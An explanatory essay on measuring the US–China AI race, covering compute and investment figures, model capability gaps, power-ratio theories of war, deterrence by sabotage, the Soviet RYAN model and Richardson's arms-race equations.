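Companies report their capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment, in their published accounts, which makes it one of the better financial indicators. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. Most of it is probably American, since Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

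The closest figure for China is a Goldman Sachs projection that internet companies would invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a post by Introl, a company in the data-centre business, reports it second-hand. The projection covers only one group of companies, so a ratio between it and an estimate of all AI capital spending would look more exact than it is.

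Announced spending is weaker evidence than spending recorded in financial accounts. The Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners launched in January 2025, is widely known as a $500 billion plan, but Stanford HAI records the planned investment as between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. OpenAI later signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing capacity that forms part of Stargate, so adding that figure to the $500 billion counts some of the same data centres twice.

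Private investment figures measure the money AI companies raise in financing rounds, such as venture capital deals. Stanford takes its figures from Quid, a data company that tracks AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. In 2025 the total was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. One American company, Anthropic, raised $13 billion in a single round that year, more than the Chinese total.

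The 23 to 1 ratio compares how much outside investors put into AI companies. It excludes what large companies spend from their own profits, which is how a firm like Google can pay for data centres. It also excludes government money, so Stanford warns that it probably understates China's spending.

### Announced money and state money

The Chinese state supports AI partly through guidance funds, which are similar to state-backed venture capital funds. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that to China's private investment since 2013 would cut the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 5.7 to about 2.4. This is a rough figure because the years do not match and some deals may be counted twice.

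Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, explain why government investment funds often look larger than they are. A local government usually pledges a little of its own capital and asks private investors and state-owned companies for much more. Anyone who credits the whole fund to the state therefore counts private money as public, including money that never arrives.

Acharya and Arnold started their own estimate with 48 funds that appeared to cover AI or other strategic technologies and had combined targets of $628 billion. Reports suggested that China's guidance funds overall had raised no more than a third of their targets. At that rate, the 48 funds would have raised at most $209 billion. If they spent a fifth of that each year, which is fast for a guidance fund, they would have invested about $40 billion in 2018. Only some of that would have gone to AI, and on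 generous assumptions Acharya and Arnold estimated the AI share at $2 billion to $8 billion, about 1% of the announced sum at most.

The same caution applies to the $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies that China announced in March 2025. If the fund raised a third of its target and spent the money evenly over ten years, it would invest about $4.6 billion a year across all those technologies.

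*A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures* (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019) found it unclear how much of the Chinese government's planned spending had taken place, who had provided the money, and who had received it. American public spending is easier to trace. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Comparing that total with China's $184 billion would be misleading, because the Chinese figure is for investment in companies.

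### Testing a $70 billion claim

Acharya and Arnold wrote their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when much larger numbers were circulating. In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was public or for research, and she did not publish her method. Commentators often treated the $70 billion as state research spending anyway. An article in *The Hill* compared it with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020, which made China seem to be outspending the Pentagon by more than 17 to 1.

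Acharya and Arnold instead began with the 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) that China's Ministry of Finance reported spending on all civilian research and development in 2018. They then estimated how much of it was for AI.

The estimate that 1 to 3% of basic research funding goes to AI uses grants from China's main science foundation as a sample. A keyword search found that 3.1% of the grant money went to projects related to AI. The foundation's own categories gave 1.2% for AI alone and 3.2% with automation included.

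Applied research and development made up most of the budget and was harder to classify. The estimate for it drew on 40 funding calls from a national research programme, which described 594 projects. Of these, 22 met a strict definition that required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or AI methods, and 85 met a broader one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. After adjustment for the size of each programme, an estimated 3 to 10% of the money concerned AI.

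Military research required the most guesswork. The ministry did not explain 308.8 billion yuan of its total for science and technology. For the upper estimate, the authors assumed that all of this money was military, though they thought that highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60% of it was for research and development, and that up to 10% of that went to AI.

| Part of the 2018 estimate | Low | High | Authors' certainty |
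|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian basic research | $0.09 billion | $0.29 billion | Low to moderate |
| Civilian applied research and development | $1.6 billion | $5.4 billion | Low |
| Military research and development | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion | Very low |
| Total | $2.0 billion | $8.4 billion | Very low |

The total is uncertain by a factor of four, and the paper advises relying only on its order of magnitude. It presents with more confidence the finding that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year, since a figure that high would require much more extreme assumptions. At the paper's exchange rate, $70 billion is about 483 billion yuan, more than the ministry's whole civilian research budget for 2018. The US government planned to spend about $5 billion in 2020, roughly $1 billion of it civilian, so the two governments were probably spending on the same scale.

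The exchange rate is another source of error. The study converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar, but Chinese salaries are lower, so a yuan spent on researchers in China buys more than its dollar value would buy in the United States. If 4 yuan bought as much research in China as a dollar did in the United States, the high estimate would be worth about $14 billion, still far below $70 billion. This adjustment makes sense for salaries but not for imported chips, which cost a Chinese laboratory at least as much as an American one.

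The study covers 2018, before the boom in large language models, so it does not show what China spends now. Its method is still useful for checking claims of large spending, because a budget can show that a figure is too high even when it cannot show the correct amount.

### How far apart are the best models?

Since chips and money are only inputs, some observers compare the models themselves. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But models can have similar scores despite a long time lag between them if the test is easy enough for every strong model to do well.

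Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem, because it gives the time since the leaders reached the follower's present level. Most such estimates compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. This is only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, but American developers release open models too.

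Epoch AI compared open and closed models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber skills. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

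Other tests give different estimates of the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well.

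The choice of measure mattered again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 could still be only a few months behind if the leading models had improved quickly just before. For an official worried about cyber attacks, the cyber result is more relevant than an average over many subjects.

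Distillation makes it even harder to infer from a model what resources went into building it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for the questions and its own training, but not for the research and computing that produced the stronger model.

A company can therefore end up with a better model than its own chips and staff would have produced, so a strong Chinese model does not prove that China has hidden data centres. Distillation could also help explain why a model does well in some subjects and badly in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tasks. The mechanism may be that American companies block their models' most dangerous cyber answers, which leaves fewer to copy. A distilled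 model's strengths and weaknesses would then both be poor guides to its developer's resources.

### Who uses the compute, and for what?

Epoch's ownership data list rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so two of the leading AI developers would rank near the bottom by chips owned.

The large owners use their chips for very different things. Google, for example, trains its own models, runs AI features in its search engine, chooses advertisements and rents computing to customers. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which use is largest at such companies. It also thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, so a national total is a poor guide to how much is available for training the most advanced models.

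In Epoch's data, "Chinese" means that the chips went to companies based in China, not that the government owns them. An analyst who treats the total as the government's own stock is wrongly including chips that belong to private companies.

Purchase records can sometimes identify a buyer. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips hidden inside larger contracts and found that most of the buying institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. This evidence is much more informative than a national total, but it covers only the contracts that investigators found. It also doesn't show how the buyers use the chips, since a university with defence ties might use them for weapons research or for coursework.

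## What can a ratio of power between two rivals show?

A count of one country's AI chips means little without a rival's count to compare it with. The usual comparison is a power ratio, which is one actor's measured resources divided by another's. Political scientists calculated such ratios for armies and steel mills long before anyone counted chips, so they have had time to find out what the ratios can predict.

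Their standard measure is the Composite Index of National Capability. It comes from the Correlates of War project, a collection of data on past wars founded in the 1960s by J. David Singer, who also wrote the formula for perceived threat. The index takes six quantities, works out each state's share of the world total, and averages the six shares. Here are two invented states:

| Share of the world total | State A | State B |
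|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 4% |
| Urban population | 16% | 6% |
| Iron and steel production | 24% | 8% |
| Energy consumption | 14% | 16% |
| Military spending | 8% | 38% |
| Military personnel | 14% | 6% |
| Index score (average) | 16% | 13% |

Researchers usually turn the two scores into a capability ratio by dividing one state's score by the sum of both. State A has 16 out of 29, or 55%, so it counts as slightly stronger, even though State B spends nearly five times as much on its forces. Similarly, by 2007 the index ranked China above the United States, which was then spending several times as much on its military.

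The average gives a percentage point of the world's steel the same weight as a percentage point of its military spending. It leaves out nuclear arsenals, computing power and the quality of weapons. Anyone building an index of AI power would also have to choose how to weigh chips against staff or electricity, so two analysts with the same data could disagree about who was ahead.

### Parity, preponderance and who wins

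Scholars have long disagreed about which ratio is dangerous. Balance-of-power theorists hold that rough equality keeps the peace because neither side can expect an easy victory, while a preponderant state is tempted to attack. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a stronger state, because a weak state dares not attack a much stronger one, and the stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested both views in 1972 on the major powers from 1820 to 1965. They found that preponderance was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth.

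*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) found that the capability ratio predicted the outcomes of militarised disputes hardly better than chance. In these disputes, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Carroll and Kenkel then applied machine learning to the same underlying data, so that an algorithm chose how to combine the components instead of averaging them. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, predicted outcomes about ten times as well.

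Both measures use the same data, so much of the capability ratio's weakness must come from its formula. But a measure ten times as good may still be only a small improvement on guessing. If the ratio removed 1% of the errors made by guessing, the better measure would remove 10%. Part of the difficulty may be that power affects which disputes happen at all. A weak state that expects to lose can give way early, and the weak states that don't may have an ally or care more about the issue.

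Carroll and Kenkel also substituted their score for the standard measure in 18 other published analyses that had used it to control for power. The new score usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build each model and on data held back to test it. When they repeated an earlier study of power and bargaining, they found, unlike the original, that conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. An observer who knows only the ratio of power would not know how the benefits are divided, and a dominant state that already has most of what is in dispute has less to fight for than one that has little.

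Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between size and security, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined attack by a major power. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

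### Turning a compute ratio into months

When everyone's resources are growing quickly, even a rival with one-sixteenth of the leader's compute may soon have as much as the leader has today.

Suppose the leader has $R$ times the follower's compute, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of $g$ every year. After $t$ years the follower has $g^t$ times what it started with, so it reaches the leader's starting level when $g^t = R$. Solving for $t$ and converting to months gives:

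$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(\text{ratio})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth})}$$

With a ratio of 16 and fivefold yearly growth, the lead is about 21 months. Developers also learn to get more out of the same chips. If this triples what each chip achieves every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the lead falls to about 12 months.

| Compute ratio | Lead at 2.5x growth a year | Lead at 5x | Lead at 15x |
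|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 7.2 | 26 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 | 36 months | 21 months | 12 months |

Epoch AI's October 2026 shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China give a ratio of 7.2, and its older data on computing clusters give a ratio of 5. The growth rate of 2.5 is how fast quarterly sales of compute have been rising.

Errors in the chip counts have a limited effect because the formula uses the logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the ratio adds about five months at fivefold annual growth. The growth rate matters more, and it depends partly on which measure the analyst chooses. An analyst could reasonably use the growth of chip sales, of the largest training runs, or of effective compute. For a ratio of 16, these measures give answers ranging from one year to three.

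The formula also assumes that the follower can keep growing, which export controls are meant to prevent. If the follower grew only threefold a year, a ratio of 16 would mean a lead of 30 months. The formula also assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. If the follower got half as much out of each chip, the effective ratio would be 32, and the 12-month lead would become 15 months.

Testers have found gaps of roughly four to seven months between models, which are mostly shorter than the leads in the table. Distillation may account for some of the difference, and so may the leading country's use of chips to serve customers rather than to train the next model.

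If both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio stays at 16 and the follower stays 21 months behind, so a lead of 21 months does not mean that the follower will catch up in 21 months. How much the lag matters depends on what the leader can do in that time that the follower cannot undo or withstand.

### Why a changing ratio can start a war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with the puzzle of why states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a peaceful deal that both prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, the stronger has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. After costs, the stronger state expects 70 from a war and the weaker one expects 10. Any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both. If they were evenly matched, the range would be 40 to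 60. The ratio of power changes which deals both would accept, but it doesn't explain why they would fail to reach one.

Disagreement about the ratio can make a deal impossible. If each state believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both 60. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think AI makes such disagreements more likely because it is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. One side might also have broken into the other's military networks, so the victim would enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is.

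A war can also start when both states agree about the ratio and expect it to change. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war would settle who owns it for good. The state that is stronger now would have a 90% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance next year. If it attacks now, it expects 90% of 200, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, which is 170. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year its rival would fight rather than leave it more than 50, so waiting is worth at most 150, and the state attacks now because it expects more from war.

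Both states would have preferred a bargain in which the declining state kept everything this year and 75 next year. The declining state would get 175 and its rival 25, compared with the 170 and 10 they could expect from a war now. But the rival cannot commit to this bargain, because by next year it could get 50 by fighting and would have no reason to settle for 25. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) identifies this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power combined with unenforceable promises, behind many explanations of war. If the shift were slower, and the declining state's chance of victory were going to fall only from 90% to 80%, waiting could bring it up to 190, and it would have no reason to attack.

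Neither state in the example is greedy in Glaser's sense. The rising state has no plan to attack anyone and would only bargain harder once it was stronger, as almost any government would. The declining state would have accepted a deal it could trust. An observer who knew only that the ratio was changing quickly could correctly warn of war without having any evidence that either side was hostile.

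This logic requires that an attack stop the shift in power. In the example, war permanently settled who owned the territory. Bombing a data centre might set a rival's AI programme back by only a year, after which the rival would have rebuilt it and would have more reason to be hostile. A preventive attack on AI is therefore attractive mainly to a government that thinks a one-year delay would be decisive.

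### Could a lead become decisive?

That belief usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). The usual route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same. A country only a year ahead when this began might end the year with weapons its rivals could not match, and could then use them to stop anyone from catching up.

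A short lead is more dangerous if defences take a long time to change. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as dependent on the pace of weapons building and the pace of scientific progress, which AI may cause to diverge. Even a modest change to an American nuclear warhead typically takes a decade. At the rate of improvement seen between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An adversary that made a similar advance in submarine detection could make a submarine obsolete while shipyards were still building it.

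Generous and his co-authors knew of no AI breakthrough, as of November 2025, that could undermine American military superiority. They take little comfort in this, because a country that made one would keep it secret. They suggest that the United States could respond by developing other ways of striking back. It has designed many that it never deployed and that do not share the weaknesses of its present forces, and it could probably keep finding new ones, though this could set off an arms race.

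Fearon is more sceptical that an advantage over a nuclear power could ever be decisive. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, bomber, mobile launcher and hidden warhead almost simultaneously, or build a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, there would be about a 37% chance that they all worked. A threatened state could lower the attacker's odds by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Much of this argument rests on the task's complexity and the limits of available information, so it does not depend on how good today's AI is.

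Fearon allows for some exceptions. He offers no counterargument to the case of an AI that could reliably control the minds of an enemy's leaders, and he accepts that a country that could disable its rival's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. His arguments also don't apply to states without nuclear weapons. A country that leads in AI might therefore be able to coerce most other countries even if it fell well short of dominating every rival.

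Governments will act on what they believe about the advantage, whether or not it is attainable. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a rival's disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect that unjustified worries could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

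### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would aggressively try to dominate through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes. They regard this arrangement as a natural result of the competition, but think governments should make it safer by talking to each other, building data centres away from cities, and watching each other's progress.

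A rival's progress triggers the plan, so no one has to know what the rival wants. That helps if intentions are as hard to read as Rosato believes. But the word "aggressive" makes intent matter again, because a government has to decide whether a new cluster of data centres is a bid for dominance or a cloud business.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments cannot make that judgement reliably. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms may matter as much and are much easier to hide. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread over many laboratories. Spying could cause a crisis, because an agent who can measure a rival's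 progress can probably steal it as well. A government that fears sabotage also has good reason to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

The article describes two errors American officials could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, and order an attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing while China gained a decisive lead.

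An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to avoid both false alarms and missed cases. Suppose a government assesses its rival 1,000 times, and the rival is close to a decisive lead on 20 of those occasions. If analysts raise the alarm in 80% of the real cases and 10% of the others, they produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms are correct. If they require stronger evidence and raise the alarm in 40% of the real cases and 1% of the others, nearly half of the alarms are correct, but they miss 12 of the 20 real cases.

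How damaging this is depends on the form the sabotage takes. A 14% chance of a catastrophe can justify a cyberattack that delays a training run by a few weeks, if the victim does not retaliate, but it is a poor reason to fire missiles at a nuclear power. Much of the disagreement about the proposal is therefore about whether sabotage would stay limited once it began.

Deterrence can work despite imperfect observation as long as restraint makes a state noticeably safer. Under the looser standard above, a state has an 80% chance of being sabotaged if it races and a 10% chance if it holds back, which is a strong reason to hold back. If analysts could barely tell a race from ordinary commercial growth, the chances might be 80% and 60%, and restraint would add little safety. AI Frontiers still considers the proposal a necessary starting point, and recommends that governments track more kinds of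 evidence and agree on clear thresholds for action.

### RYAN

The Soviet Union once tried to turn the balance of power into a single number that would warn of an attack. The programme was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The fullest public account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which spells the name VRYAN. The report was classified until 2015, and parts of it are still blacked out.

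The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer model. It developed one in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received monthly results.

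The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and expressed Soviet power relative to it:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of that point, but the source of the claim is redacted. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, and could not establish how much the scores influenced the Politburo's thinking. According to a study on the CIA's website, Soviet leaders wanted warning from RYAN more to strike new American missile sites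 first than to prepare for retaliation.

The model did not measure American intent. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it gained decisive superiority, and the computer estimated how close the country was to that point. A peaceful United States with the same economy and forces would have produced the same score of 45.

Because the American score was fixed at 100, a fall in the Soviet score from 50 to 45 could mean either that American power had grown by 11% or that Soviet power had shrunk by 10%. A stagnating Soviet economy could therefore raise the estimated danger of an American attack even if nothing had changed in the United States. The board suspected that Soviet leaders still found the numbers persuasive because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

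RYAN also involved ordinary spying. KGB officers abroad had orders to look for preparations for an attack, which should be better evidence of intent than economic strength is. But military rehearsals can look like such preparations. In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, during which some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

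American agencies disagreed for years about whether the fear was genuine. In two intelligence estimates in 1984, analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, analysts still judged in a December 1987 estimate that the top leaders as a whole had not considered a surprise peacetime attack a serious prospect, but the reports about RYAN were accepted as reliable in another estimate in 1988. The board concluded that the fear was real, at least for some Soviet leaders, though it called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years trying to get the board's report released, thinks the report settles the matter, but historians have disagreed vehemently.

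The board also used American simulations to estimate what an accurate model like RYAN would have shown. After a surprise American attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about 1,500 nuclear warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 they needed for their military objectives. Soviet planners had reason to worry about that shortfall. But on Fearon's reasoning, an American president who expected even a small fraction of those 1,500 warheads to reach American cities would have had little to gain from attacking, whatever score the model gave the Soviet Union.

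## Does an arms race show that either side is hostile?

A score like RYAN's compares two countries' strength but doesn't measure how much each is reacting to the other. In an arms race, each side adds to its forces because the other has added to its own. If two countries' armies grow for unrelated reasons, the countries are not in an arms race, however fast that growth is.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, defines an arms race more narrowly, as an enduring rivalry between two hostile powers that leads them to compete for military capability. Under this definition, an observer has to establish hostility before calling a competition an arms race, so the label cannot be used as evidence of hostility. The broader definition leaves open whether either side means harm.

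### The security dilemma

A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states have fewer ways to make themselves safer without threatening others. The article shaped most later work on the dilemma.

Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The same ships could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its navy as a weapon against Britain, but argues that the British often overlooked how vulnerable German trade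 and colonies already were to the British navy.

The dilemma is worse for states that could not survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, because it was an island and politically stable. Austria had strong powers on its borders and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller neighbours. Much of the difference in their conduct came from Austria's location, but an observer who judged the two by their conduct would have thought Austria more aggressive.

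*The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Jervis with explaining how states with compatible goals can still end up competing and even at war. Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Jervis thinks the danger varies and is lower when defending is easier than attacking. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, joining an arms race is almost no evidence of a great power's motives, because nearly any great power would do the same. If Jervis is right, an arms race is more suspicious when both countries could easily defend themselves than when neither could.

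### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did important work on weather forecasting, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model follows the arms of two countries, $x$ and $y$, over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g$$

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast that country's arms are growing. Three things determine it:

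- **Fear of the rival** ($ky$ and $lx$). The more arms the rival has, the faster a country adds its own. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes $k$ and $l$ as mutual fear.
- **The burden of cost** ($-ax$ and $-by$). The more arms a country already has, the more it feels the expense, which slows further growth.
- **Grievance** ($g$ and $h$). This is a constant push to arm that does not depend on the rival's forces. It is negative for a country that is content.

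Smith cites Britain's naval policy before 1914 as a real example of such a reaction. The policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so if each of those navies added a ship, Britain had to add two.

Suppose two countries fear each other a good deal but have no grievances, with $k = l = 3$, $a = b = 2$ and $g = h = 0$. When both have the same quantity of arms, $x$, each country's arms grow at a rate of $3x - 2x = x$, which equals their current level. They multiply by about 2.7 every year without limit.

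Now take two countries that are less afraid but do have grievances, with $k = l = 1$, $a = b = 2$ and $g = h = 1$. With equal arms, each equation becomes $x - 2x + 1$, or $1 - x$. Arms grow while they are below 1, shrink while they are above it, and settle at 1. If all four countries start with arms of 0.1, their levels develop as follows:

| Year | Fearful pair, no grievances | Less fearful pair, with grievances |
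|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 5.46 | 0.98 |

The pair with no grievances is the one whose arms grow without limit. If ill will means grievance, an observer who took such growth as a sign of ill will would suspect the wrong pair. In this model, arms escalate when the product of the two fear terms, $kl$, exceeds the product of the two cost terms, $ab$. In the first pair $kl$ is 9 and $ab$ is 4, while in the second $kl$ is 1 and $ab$ is 4. Grievances are not part of this condition, but they affect the level at which a stable pair settles, and they can start a build-up between countries that have no arms.

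Adding a third country can produce escalation too. Suppose $k$ is 1.5 and $a$ is 2 for every country, with no grievances. Any two of them would gradually disarm, because 1.5 is less than 2. If three such countries each react to both of the others, the fear term doubles to 3 and all three build up arms without limit, even though their motives haven't changed.

A high $k$ can reflect ambition as well as fear. A country that wants enough superiority to conquer its neighbour will also respond strongly to every weapon the neighbour buys, and the same equation describes both motives. The worked cases therefore show that arms can escalate between countries that only fear each other, but they do not show that countries in a runaway race are innocent.

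### How far the equations can be trusted

Richardson said the equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and their money is limited. A build-up that is endless in the equations would have to end in war, bankruptcy or a change of policy, and the equations do not predict which.

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But as Smith points out, other causes produce the same curve. Each country's spending may grow because of its own arms industry, with no reaction to the other, or both may be responding to a third country. For the same reason, it is hard to infer an AI race from a graph of growth. Sales of AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but demand for AI services could account for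 that growth even if no country feared a rival.

Smith concludes that data on military spending provide only limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like one of the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Results can change with the exchange rate or the form of the equation, and researchers have enough freedom in these choices to keep trying alternatives until the results match what they already believed.

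### Do arms races lead to war?

An arms race could be a bad sign even if it were no evidence of motives, because it might lead to war. Grey thought one had led to war in 1914. But History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* notes that the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong, since many people blamed the Second World War on the failure of Britain, France and the United States to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

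Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929, so most wars may start without one. The count doesn't show how many arms races end in war, which is what someone observing an arms race would want to know.

In a 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those 28 (82%) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4%). Other researchers could not replicate the result and objected to his choice of cases. He also counted each pair of enemies in a large war separately, so one war could appear several times, and the First World War strongly affected the percentages.

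Susan Sample later tried to settle the argument and concluded that disputes were more likely to end in war if both sides had been building up their arms. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* that researchers still needed to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious.

Samples made up of disputes also leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) dealt with this by starting from long-standing rivalries, whether or not a dispute had occurred. They still found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, which counts against the idea that arms races generally keep the peace. Sample's more recent findings suggest that nuclear weapons may reduce the danger.

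The states that race, though, are probably the ones that already had the most to fight about. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 of 100 dangerous rivalries produce an arms race, and 20 of 100 mild ones do. Suppose 30% of dangerous rivalries and 5% of mild ones end in war, whether or not the states arm. Then 25 of the 100 rivalries with a race end in war, compared with 10 of the 100 without one. A researcher would find that rivalries with a race end in war two and a half times as often, although the arms caused none of the wars.

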